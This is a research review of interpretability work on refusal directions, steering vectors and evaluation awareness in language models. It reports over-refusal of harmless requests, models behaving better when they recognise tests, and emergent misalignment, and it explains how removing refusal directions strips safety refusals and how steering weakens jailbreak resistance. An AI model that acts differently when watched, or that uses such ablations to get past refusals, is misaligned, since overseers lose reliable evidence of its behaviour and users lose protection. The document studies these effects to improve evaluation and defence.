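Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further directions by optimization instead of averaging. They counted a direction as controlling refusal if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and if removing it stopped refusals of harmful requests while leaving answers to harmless ones alone. They then searched for whole regions in which every direction met these conditions. The regions had the form of a cone:

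C = {λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N}, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

Here b₁ to b_N are perpendicular directions of length one. In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂, which contains 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂. Unlike a subspace, the cone excludes combinations with negative coefficients, such as b₁ − b₂, because subtracting b₂ would work against refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions sampled from a cone had only a weak effect, and this happened at fewer dimensions in the smaller Qwen models. So five is roughly the number of dimensions at which the directions' control over refusal weakens, not a count of separate refusal mechanisms.

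Perpendicular directions might seem to be separate mechanisms by definition. If r and v are at right angles, removing v leaves the reading along r exactly as it was:

r·(x − (x·v)v) = x·r

But this holds only at the point of the edit. Later layers compute their outputs from the edited activation, so those outputs can have a different component along r. Wollschläger and colleagues took a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

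They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions satisfy it if removing either one does not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other at any layer examined. Unlike ordinary orthogonality, this condition depends on how the network processes the directions as well as the angle between them. A search under the stricter condition still found several refusal directions, though those found later had weaker effects. The effects accumulated when the directions were combined, which is the best evidence that they work through partly different mechanisms. Because the search trained every direction towards the same target answers, it may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

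The same work suggests that the original difference-of-means direction carried more than refusal. Removing it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, in all seven chat models compared. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing a direction optimized to spare harmless answers lowered scores about 40% less on average, so part of the loss came from other information along the original direction.

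*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, another 2025 study, examined how safety training changed Llama 3 8B and reported compatible results. One dominant direction governed refusal, alongside several smaller, distinct ones. The 2024 claim still holds as an approximation, and a fairly good one for harmful requests.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of non-compliance in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Six kinds concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things a model cannot do, such as processing a recording or having a personal history. Two more concern requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last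 is over-refusal, the mistaken refusal of a harmless request that sounds dangerous.

For each kind, they computed a difference of means between refused prompts and benign ones. They report that two of these directions typically have a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6. The full set of 55 pairs, which they report only for Gemma, covers a wider range. Hate speech and help with crimes have a cosine of 0.92, while over-refusal and incomplete requests are nearly perpendicular, at −0.06. The safety directions and over-refusal form one cluster, and the directions for impossible or unclear requests form another. Directions estimated from different prompts of the same kind had average cosines of about 0.96 or more, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between kinds.

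A cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions is weaker evidence of a shared refusal mechanism than it looks, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same point, the average activation of one pool of benign prompts. If the averages of two refusal categories and of the benign pool are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions from the benign corner meet at 60 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.5. This would happen even if the categories had nothing in common except being different from the benign prompts, so evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from interventions.

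The directions might also reflect the subjects of the prompts. Joad and colleagues found that each category spanned many subjects, with politics and law appearing in all 11. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different sort of refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, a direction rebuilt from these prompts raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites towards safety added only 4 to 7 refusals each, and two other rewrites added none. The directions seem to partly track the reason for refusing.

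#### Strengthening any of them

The steering test used 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. WildGuard, an automatic classifier, classified the answers. On a difficult set of responses, it matched the human label in 96.3% of the cases where three annotators agreed. At the steering strength used for the main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones, whichever direction the researchers amplified. Results for Llama and Qwen were similar, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen.

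A model that refuses nearly everything has little room left to show differences between directions. The comparison on Gemma at four strengths is more informative:

| Strength | Safety cluster: harmful refused | Safety cluster: benign refused | Other cluster: harmful refused | Other cluster: benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 93–97% | 21–29% | 89–95% | 20–24% |
| Second | 95–99% | 56–82% | 91–96% | 38–40% |
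| Third | 99–100% | 96–100% | 94–100% | 47–71% |
| Strongest | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

(These runs probably began with fewer benign refusals than the 50% in the main test. The corresponding runs for Llama began at 26%.)

At the third strength the clusters are clearly different, so the near-identical results hold only at higher strengths. Much of the difference, though, is in how much strength each direction needs to have a similar effect. The direction for crimes reached 98% refusal of harmful prompts and 66% of benign ones at the second strength, while the direction for indeterminate requests reached 98% and 71% at the third. The directions that need more strength seem to give much the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones, but 100 prompts of each kind are too few to detect small differences.

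The manner of refusal did change with the direction. When a model was asked how to steal from an elderly woman, steering along one direction produced the reply that it was only an AI and could not act in the world. Steering along another produced the reply that the request made no sense. On Gemma, two of the directions for impossible requests led to refusals that always cited the model's limits, while the direction for crimes led to refusals that cited safety 88% of the time. The pattern was less consistent on the other models, where some directions from the non-safety cluster mostly produced safety refusals.

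#### Removing one of them

Joad and colleagues also removed a direction derived from safety prompts. This eliminated almost all of Gemma's refusals in most of the safety categories and reduced its refusals of benign prompts to nearly zero. But Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the requests that were incomplete, indeterminate, beyond its abilities or based on treating it as human. It had refused all of these requests before. The remaining refusal rates in the same categories were 11% to 49% for Llama and 15% to 47% for Qwen, but the starting rates for these two models are unknown because the researchers had chosen the prompts based on Gemma's behaviour.

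A direction built from all 11 categories suppressed refusal more broadly. In the main results, it stopped 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. The averages over five random samples of prompts, given in an appendix, were only 35% to 46%, so the broad effect occurs in some samples but is not reliable across them.

Removing a direction built from a single category mostly had little effect. On Gemma, none of these directions, including those built from safety prompts, stopped more than about 14% of refusals in a pool drawn from all categories. This is hard to reconcile with the large effect of the other safety direction, and it suggests that the effect depends a good deal on which prompts are averaged to make the direction. It also means that most of Gemma's 11 directions pass only half of the test that Arditi and colleagues applied, because adding them produces refusal but removing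 them leaves most refusals in place.

### Why a small geometric change can have a large effect

Suppose two refusal directions r and s have a cosine of 0.5. Removing r from s leaves s − 0.5r, whose length is

√(1 − 0.5²) = 0.866

So 87% of the length of s remains. The figure is 92% at a cosine of 0.4 and 80% at 0.6. Yet removing a safety direction from Gemma eliminated more than half of the other kinds of refusal, which one would expect to stay almost intact given how much of s remains.

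Length measures how much of the vector remains, but behaviour depends on which part later layers read. Suppose a request shifts the activation by 4 along s, which gives a reading of 2 along r. Removing the component along r lowers the reading along s to 3 and the reading along r to 0. Later layers would lose a quarter of the signal if they read along s and all of it if they read along r, even though the shift keeps 87% of its length.

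Refusal also works somewhat like a threshold. If the model refuses whenever the reading along s exceeds 3.2, a fall from 4 to 3 turns a refusal into an answer. As the work on independence showed, removing one direction can also weaken other refusal directions later in the model. Self-repair has the opposite effect, so the cosine alone can't predict how much behaviour will change or the limits of that change.

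### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for a component that the refusal directions share. In both Gemma and Llama, they ranked features for each category by how much more often each feature was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Steering along the average of ten top features raised refusal and over-refusal about as much as steering along the original directions, while random features had weaker and more erratic effects. The top features could also reconstruct each category's direction closely, with cosines of about 0.85 to 0.97.

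The lists overlapped heavily. Gemma's dictionary has 16,384 features at each layer studied, and between 878 and 893 of them were among the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. The other features on the lists served one or a few categories, such as requests to draw a picture or to predict an exact date. On this account, every refusal direction mixes the shared core with some specialized features. Amplifying any such mixture amplifies the core, which moves the model towards refusing, and the specialized features influence the wording.

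The account fits the steering results well, but the core is probably smaller than the overlap count suggests. A list of 1,000 features is long enough to include some that barely separate refused prompts from answered ones, and using the same benign prompts for most categories makes the lists more alike. It is also unclear what the shared features represent. One was labeled "malware and doxxing requests" based on examples about crime, but was given a label about translating attached media based on examples of unsupported requests.

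### Rich representation, narrow control

A model can represent many distinctions among requests and still base its decision to refuse on a small part of that information. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reads a single refusal score from the model's internal state just before the model answers. A linear classifier trained on the same state could tell ten kinds of harm apart with an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.497 for shuffled labels. The state therefore holds far more information than the score, though the model may not use the extra detail.

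A model's judgement that a request is harmful can be separate from its decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) tested this by asking models whether a request could cause harm. When the request was harmless, steering along a harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though it makes a model decline ordinary requests. The researchers later conceded that the refusal direction may mainly produce words of refusal, and that it is an open question whether models have a deeper concept of declining.

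*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found the same separation in a multilingual model. The cosine between the direction for harm and the change in activations that accompanies a refusal was at most 0.10 at any layer. The model detected harm in all the languages tested, most strongly in English, but refused unevenly across them, so recognizing harm is evidently not enough to make a model refuse.

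A monitor that reads only the refusal direction measures whether the model is about to decline, so it may miss cases where the model has represented a request as harmful but is about to comply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a monitor that reads harmfulness instead. On harmful requests disguised by persuasive language, it reached 75% accuracy with one Qwen model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But the harmfulness directions varied more by type of risk than the refusal direction did, so such a monitor needs examples of each type it is supposed to cover.

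A refusal direction can also change when a model is trained further. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse: imitation of good answers, imitation with written reasoning, and preference between better and worse answers. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. Training with reasoning produced the direction furthest from the rest. A monitor fitted to one version of a model may therefore be inaccurate on the next. This complicates audits such as *RAS* (2026), which compares versions by how their activations on fixed prompts align with refusal, and makes that method's calibration against actual behaviour important.

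Steering a model strongly along a single refusal direction makes it refuse benign requests along with harmful ones, as the results of Joad and colleagues show. It can also damage unrelated abilities. When Nguyen and colleagues steered a Llama model trained by imitation towards refusal, its accuracy on a set of general knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5%, and to zero with stronger steering. The corresponding Gemma model stayed at 53% to 55%. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) amplifies refusal only when an activation already points in that direction. This should reduce refusals of benign requests, but which requests receive the extra protection still depends on a measurement along one direction.

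*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models so that harmfulness and refusal rise together. The training covered both reading the request and writing the answer, because harm is often detectable in the activations during the answer even when it wasn't during the request. Averaged over four types of attack, the success rate fell by a factor of about 4.7 in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models also refused fewer benign requests than before, with no general loss of ability. The tests covered only attacks through prompts, so they don't show how well the coupling would hold up against someone who can alter the model itself.

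Spreading refusal more widely is another possible defence, but training does not reliably achieve it. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* that a method meant to harden Llama 2 7B had concentrated refusal in two components. Nguyen and colleagues looked for refusal that was widely spread, could be strengthened without harming other abilities, and could still be corrected by small edits, but none of their three training methods achieved all three. When many Gemma components contributed about equally, steering one attention head had little effect, which they attribute to the other components compensating. That redundancy could protect refusal against a local failure, but it would also make it harder for a developer to fix over-refusal with a local edit.

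## Side effects of steering sycophancy and other traits

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by praising a poor essay or agreeing with a false claim. Like malice and fabrication, it can appear in answers on any subject. It is harder to score than refusal, which usually shows in the first few words of an answer. Researchers have nevertheless found single vectors that strengthen or weaken such traits, but these vectors may also change other behavior.

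### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for traits of character. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reimplements their method in these steps:

1. Write five pairs of instructions. In each pair, one instruction calls for the trait and the other discourages it.
2. Have the model answer questions under both instructions, and keep the suitable answers.
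3. At one layer, average the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over all answers to the same instruction.
4. Within each pair, subtract the average for the discouraging instruction from the average for the encouraging one.
5. Average the five differences. The result is the persona vector v.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the vector comes from layer 20 of 28, where steering worked best. The model generates its own examples, so nobody has to collect and label sycophantic text.

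A developer can monitor the reading along v, since a rise during a conversation or after further training is a warning sign. The developer can also steer against the trait by subtracting v. Preventative steering instead adds v during fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task.

Adding an unwanted trait during training can, counterintuitively, prevent a model from learning it. Suppose the training examples happen to be sycophantic, and a model can imitate them only if its activations reach 4 along the vector v. Without steering, training would change the weights until they produced that 4. If the developer adds 4 along v during training, the weights can stay as they are, and the activations return to their original value along v once the developer removes the vector at deployment. If the developer added 5 instead, training would change the weights to offset the extra unit.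 In *Inoculation Adapters*, a coefficient of 5 worked better than 1.

Chen and colleagues preferred preventative steering to subtracting the vector afterwards because it preserved the model's general abilities better. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that they did not test whether it also preserved refusal.

In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed the opposite approach, concept ablation fine-tuning. It projects unwanted concept directions out of the activations during fine-tuning, so the model can't use those directions to fit the training examples. With both methods, the developer must know in advance which trait the training data might teach.

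### A shared direction for emergent misalignment

Some of the best evidence that a small intervention can control a broad trait comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task leads to broad bad behaviour. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Research in 2025 found that models trained on different narrow datasets arrive at nearly the same direction in the residual stream. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews the ablation results for one such model, which gave misaligned answers 17% of the time:

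| Where the direction was removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 17% |
| Activations at every layer | 0.25% |
| Activations at layer 24 only | 4% |
| The update that fine-tuning added to the model | 13% |

Removing one direction everywhere eliminated more than 98% of the misaligned answers. Removing it at a single layer left about a quarter of them, which fits the earlier evidence that later layers can supply a concept again. Fine-tuning had added a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. More surprisingly, removing the direction from the adapter's own contribution left three quarters of the misalignment (last row). The adapter evidently pushed activations in other directions too, and later layers converted those changes into the shared direction.

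*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a similar split. Removing a small subspace from the activations abolished misalignment, but removing it from the weight gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, did not. So a direction can be useful for controlling a behaviour without being the only way training can produce it. This doesn't refute preventative steering or concept ablation fine-tuning, because both act on activations during training rather than on the gradient. But it means that successfully ablating a direction in a finished model is weak evidence that blocking the same direction during training would have prevented the trait.

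The method is also limited in practice because it requires a misaligned model. Researchers obtained the shared direction by comparing such a model with the same model before it became misaligned. As with refusal, the full representation may have several dimensions, a possibility acknowledged in the 2025 work.

### When the examples disagree

The average effect of a steering vector can hide many failures. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours on Llama 2 7B, an older chat model from Meta. Each vector came from 250 pairs of answers to two-choice questions. Braun then measured whether adding the vector moved the model towards the answer showing the behaviour, using 500 other questions per behaviour.

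On average, the vector changed the model's answers in the intended direction. But with each of seven ways of writing the training prompts, 29% to 43% of the test questions moved the wrong way. The share for individual behaviours ranged from 3% to 50%, and at 50% the vector is no better than chance at moving answers in the intended direction.

Braun traced the difference between behaviours to how well the individual examples agreed. Each pair of answers gives a difference vector Δᵢ, and the steering vector s is their average. Braun measured agreement as the average cosine between each Δᵢ and s. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer reversals. Steering also worked better where the two kinds of answer were further apart along s, relative to their spread.

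Disagreement also shortens the vector, because opposing differences cancel. If all the differences have length L and the average cosine between two of them is c, then with many examples

‖s‖ ≈ L√c

For the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference was about twice as long as s, so c was about 0.25. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, so c was at most about 0.06 and the differences for a typical pair of examples were almost perpendicular. Even in the most steerable behaviours, then, the examples were far from sharing a single direction. The lengths of the differences, relative to their average, varied about as much in steerable behaviours as in unsteerable ones, so the problem was mainly that the differences pointed in different directions.

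This gives developers a quick check to run before they deploy a vector, but increasing the agreement among examples doesn't necessarily make steering more reliable. When Braun put contrasting instructions before the questions, the examples agreed much more closely, and vectors built from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector for most behaviours, but steering was no more reliable. This is probably because every example then contained the same instruction, and its wording produced a common shift that had little to do with how the model would answer an uninstructed question. Persona vectors also rely on contrasting instructions, so close agreement among their examples should reassure a developer less than Braun's correlation would suggest.

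Steering vectors built from different prompt formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 for the same behaviour, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that the unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour, and that adding the same vector every time is too simple a method for some behaviours. This evidence all comes from one model choosing between two answers, so the percentages may be quite different for a newer model writing freely.

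### Several concepts in one vector

A steering vector that reliably changes its intended trait may also change other things. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from earlier work. A vector for happiness made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and steering along a feature for awareness of gender bias increased age bias.

To see what a vector contains, they matched each activation from one kind of text with the most similar activation from the other kind and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features on the differences. One of the vectors contrasted medical questions with general instructions. Adding the whole vector pushed answers towards a mixture of cell signalling, disease, medical research and even fuel consumption in heavy traffic. Adding a single feature mostly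 pushed answers towards one subject, such as treatments.

Steering with parts of the medical vector introduced more consistent concepts than steering with the whole vector. The researchers used a judge model to name the main concept that steering had introduced into each of 128 answers, then computed how similar these names were to one another. The average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the whole vector and 0.33 to 0.46 for its parts, depending on the model and layer. Some of this gain came from discarding features that were hard to interpret. The method worked less clearly on one vector for unsafe text, which was already concentrated on cyberattacks.

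The opposite problem occurs when several named traits turn out to be one. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five traits of an AI agent, including deference, persistence and eagerness to use tools. Requests for help from the user made up 78% of the unsteered model's tool calls. The paper concludes that all five vectors act on a single axis of agency. If so, a developer who turned down one of these traits would also turn down the others. The persistence vector, which came from the weakest probe, failed altogether.

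### Steering and harmful requests

The most worrying side effect is weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. Ordinary tests can miss this. *STR* (2026) describes experiments by Goyal and Daumé in which steering preserved general abilities and normal refusal but made models less robust to adversarial prompts.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measured the loss and tried to repair it. Their main tests covered three behaviours: corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction; power-seeking; and self-awareness, which here means confidence in being a capable text model. They added each vector to three open models and submitted harmful requests, either plainly or with one of six jailbreaks. They then tried two corrections. One removed the standard refusal direction from the steering vector. The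 other, which they call CAST, removed a direction that it learned for each vector. The averages over all behaviours and attacks were:

| Success rate of harmful requests | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed from the vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

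Removing the standard refusal direction left 55% to 87% of the increase in place. Li and Kasneci attribute this to refusal having several directions, so a given vector may disturb a direction other than the standard one.

These figures are for strengthening the behaviours, but a developer would normally want to weaken a trait like power-seeking. Weakening it affected safety differently in different models. Subtracting the power-seeking vector raised the success rate of harmful requests by an average of 6.6 points on Llama, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on the two Qwen models.

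The evidence on sycophancy is much more limited. Li and Kasneci tested it only on Qwen2.5-7B, and only by adding the vector, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer reduces sycophancy. The original vector raised the average success rate of harmful requests by 10.6 points but barely changed sycophancy, raising the model's score by only 0.047 on a ten-point scale. The corrected vector brought the success rate to 5.5 points below the unsteered rate and raised the sycophancy score by 0.226, but there was almost no intended effect for the correction to preserve.

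### Whether the damage is separable

Li and Kasneci argue that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part. CAST projects a direction r out of the steering vector v and rescales the result to the length of v. An optimizer chooses r so that the steered model is at least as likely as the unsteered one to begin its answer to a harmful request with words of refusal. The corrected vector must have nearly the same effect as the original on prompts about the target behaviour, and it must not increase refusals of harmless requests.

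At the standard strength, the learned correction removed all of the average increase on the Qwen models and 93% of it on Llama. It also worked against three kinds of attack that were not used to optimize it. The corrected vectors had 105% of the original vectors' intended effect on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. Compared with the original vectors, they raised refusals of harmless requests by at most about 4 points.

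The correction removed less of the damage when steering was stronger. When Li and Kasneci increased the strength of the corrigibility vector on Llama by half, the original vector raised the success rate by an average of 42 points across the seven kinds of request, and the corrected vector raised it by 7. For one attack, which dictates how the answer should begin, the corrected vector still raised the rate by 12.5 points, about a quarter of the original's 47.2. The optimizer was trained only on vectors at half the standard strength or less, well below the strength tested here.

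The correction transfers only partly from one trait to another. The learned directions for different behaviours had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. Removing the average of the three main directions from the sycophancy vector left 4.7 of the 10.6 added points, or 44%. A developer therefore has to repeat the optimization for each new vector, which takes one to two hours on a single high-end processor.

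On both Qwen models, harmful requests succeeded less often after the correction than without any steering. That is good for safety, but it complicates the claim of separability, because removing damage can at most restore the original rate. Geometry offers one explanation. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation controls the trait and the second controls compliance with harmful requests. A vector v = (1, 0) affects only the trait. Take r = (0.5, 0.87), so that v·r = 0.5. Projecting r out of v gives

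(1, 0) − 0.5 × (0.5, 0.87) ≈ (0.75, −0.43)

and scaling it back to length one gives (0.87, −0.50). The new vector keeps most of its effect on the trait and now pushes against harmful compliance, although v contained no harmful part to remove. An optimizer that may choose any r can use projection to add refusal as well as to take damage away. Some of the improvement may still be real removal, since the original vectors did raise the success rate, but the results don't show how much.

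Other tests suggest that the useful and harmful parts of these vectors are closely mixed. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints for corrigibility on Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the corrigibility score fell by 4.2, whereas the original vector had raised it by 1.7. Removing two learned directions instead of one from the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-7B made harmful requests slightly less successful, but cut the intended effect from 1.11 to 0.49. The useful and harmful effects can be separated to a considerable extent, but only by a search that measures both.

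The correction also did not reduce the damage to mathematical ability. On Llama, the original vectors lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the corrected ones lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2. Li and Kasneci therefore showed only that a steering effect can be separated from a loss of resistance to harmful requests. They showed this for three behaviours on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and for three more behaviours on the smallest of these models. One of the additional vectors, which made answers shorter, supports the claim better than sycophancy does, because its intended effect was large and the correction barely changed it.

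### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by asking it to behave differently or by training it further. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The task was to work a given concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model scored how clearly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2.

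They measured eleven possible side effects:

- two for the quality of answers: fluency and relevance to the instruction
- four for ability: general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and following precise instructions
- five for safety and reliability: truthfulness, two forms of social bias, harmful compliance and false refusal

The composite score is the average loss across these measures, each as a fraction of its full range. Stronger steering generally produced both more of the concept and more damage. The most effective steering method, which learns how strongly to intervene on each token at every layer, raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30, with a composite score of 0.12. No steering method produced more of the concept than a purpose-written prompt without also doing more damage. This held for nearly all of a million random weightings of the eleven measures, though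 less often (92% for the larger model) when a few measures dominated the weighting.

A further test on the larger model allows a direct comparison of the main approaches, with each at the strength that gave its best overall result:

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Learned steering at every layer | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
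| Fine-tuning a small adapter | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

(All scores run from 0 to 2. The row for fine-tuning the whole model covers 15 concepts and the others cover 50.)

The difference-of-means vector, on which most work on traits is based, did poorly, and the sparse autoencoder feature did worse. Evidently, a feature that is easy to interpret is not always useful for controlling the model. Moving from English to four other languages raised the vector's loss of relevance from 0.38 to 0.67, while the prompt's rose only from 0.04 to 0.08.

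Yang and colleagues tested inserting topics, where prompting has an advantage because chat models are trained to follow instructions. That advantage may not extend to suppressing a trait. In the hiring experiments, anti-bias instructions failed in realistic settings where an edit to the activations worked. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found that the comparison depends on the behaviour. Steering raised hallucination scores by over 60 points more than prompting did, and it had a clear advantage for power-seeking and sycophancy. For specific roles, such as Marie Curie or a doctor, steering scored 40 to 60 points lower than prompting.

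Those gains came from making bad traits stronger. Safety training probably makes a model resist prompts to fabricate, and a steering vector can bypass that resistance. A prompt not to fabricate has the same aim as the training, so steering could have a much smaller advantage over prompting when the goal is to reduce fabrication.

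## Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Before release, developers test a model in simulated situations, such as a user asking for help with a crime. The model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, its scores overstate how safely it will behave in ordinary use. Evaluators therefore use steering to suppress the concept of a test inside the model, then repeat the tests to see whether its behaviour gets worse. Steering can also weaken refusal as a side effect, which is unwanted in a deployed model. In these tests, evaluators can mistake that side effect for a result of the model no longer recognizing the test.

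According to the system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, received early versions of the model in January 2026. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but it declined to give a formal assessment because the model remarked so often on being in a test. The UK AI Security Institute, using different tasks, found such remarks in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. Yet when the institute asked Opus 4.6 which of two conversations was a test, the model chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. A model can evidently mention tests less while recognizing them better. Researchers can easily count remarks about tests, or spoken awareness, but they have to estimate unspoken awareness from the model's activations.

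### Two readings of worse behaviour

Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests in a test, but only 50% once an evaluator has suppressed its awareness of the test. The model may refuse more often when it recognizes a test, in which case 50% is the better forecast of its refusal rate in deployment. But the intervention may instead have damaged refusal directly. In that case 60% is still the better forecast, because users will get the model without the intervention.

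Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, explain how such damage could arise. A steering vector for test awareness may overlap with representations that affect safety behaviour independently of that awareness. The worry is realistic because, in earlier work they cite, steering vectors for various properties changed how often jailbreaks succeeded because the vectors overlapped with a refusal direction.

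Suppression could also mislead evaluators when awareness does cause refusal. Anthropic suggests that wondering about a test may be part of how a model recognizes misuse, and that the model would do the same with real requests. In one Anthropic simulation that fits this idea, Claude Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant on a darknet marketplace, and a simulated user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model declined, and its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, but a tool that translates activations into text described the exchange as a safety evaluation. A real request for uranium would look just as contrived, so the model might well suspect a test and refuse then too.

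The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that this hypothesis should not be very difficult to test. But a direct test requires knowing how the model behaves in deployment, which is what evaluators are trying to estimate.

### A model with a known answer

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to behave differently in tests and in deployment, so that they would know how it behaved when deployed. They took their steering vector from the model before this training, so the vector could not simply encode the behaviour they had added.

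Feng and colleagues reused the recipe and describe it as a difference of means over 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are currently being tested:" and "You are currently being deployed:". Steering the trained model away from the test side made it behave more as it did in deployment, even though the prompt still contained a cue that the model was being tested.

This is the best evidence that steering can reveal hidden behaviour, because the researchers could compare the steered behaviour with a known answer. However, the model was designed so that its behaviour depended on whether it thought it was being tested. In an ordinary model, refusal depends on many things at once and there is no known answer to compare with, so the same vector might both reveal hidden behaviour and damage refusal in a single run.

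### Anthropic's inhibition experiments

Anthropic has repeatedly used this approach on its own models before release. An early case was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose representations of fake or suspicious content grew stronger during training, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When researchers suppressed such representations, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more.

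Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a more controlled version. The researchers took vectors from contrasting prompts and from sparse autoencoder features. They inhibited each vector at the middle layer, at a strength of a quarter of the average length of an activation. Stronger steering began to produce degenerate text. The main measure was an automated audit, in which another AI model set up scenarios, played the other parts, and looked for misaligned behaviour.

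Inhibition usually made the model say less often that it was being tested, and modestly increased misaligned behaviour. Inhibiting random features had similar but weaker effects, so Anthropic concluded that some of the increase, though probably not all, came from steering itself. The steered model showed more of the mildly concerning behaviour that it already showed without steering, but nothing new or extreme.

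Narrower tests gave mixed results. Some of the vectors slightly increased blackmail in a simulated company, while random vectors did not. Rates of sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime did not change. On tests of sycophancy and willingness to help deceive a user, several vectors made the model behave worse, others made it behave better, and random vectors sometimes had effects of similar size. The model rarely mentioned being tested in these two settings even without the vectors. Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested mattered less in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, although the vectors and tests differed.

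For Opus 4.6, Anthropic inhibited vectors at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average length of a middle-layer activation. The controls were vectors from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Of four vectors related to testing, only one clearly increased misaligned behaviour when inhibited. It contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI having a conversation. With this vector inhibited, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 did without steering, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase was in cooperation with users' misuse and with harmful instructions from a developer.

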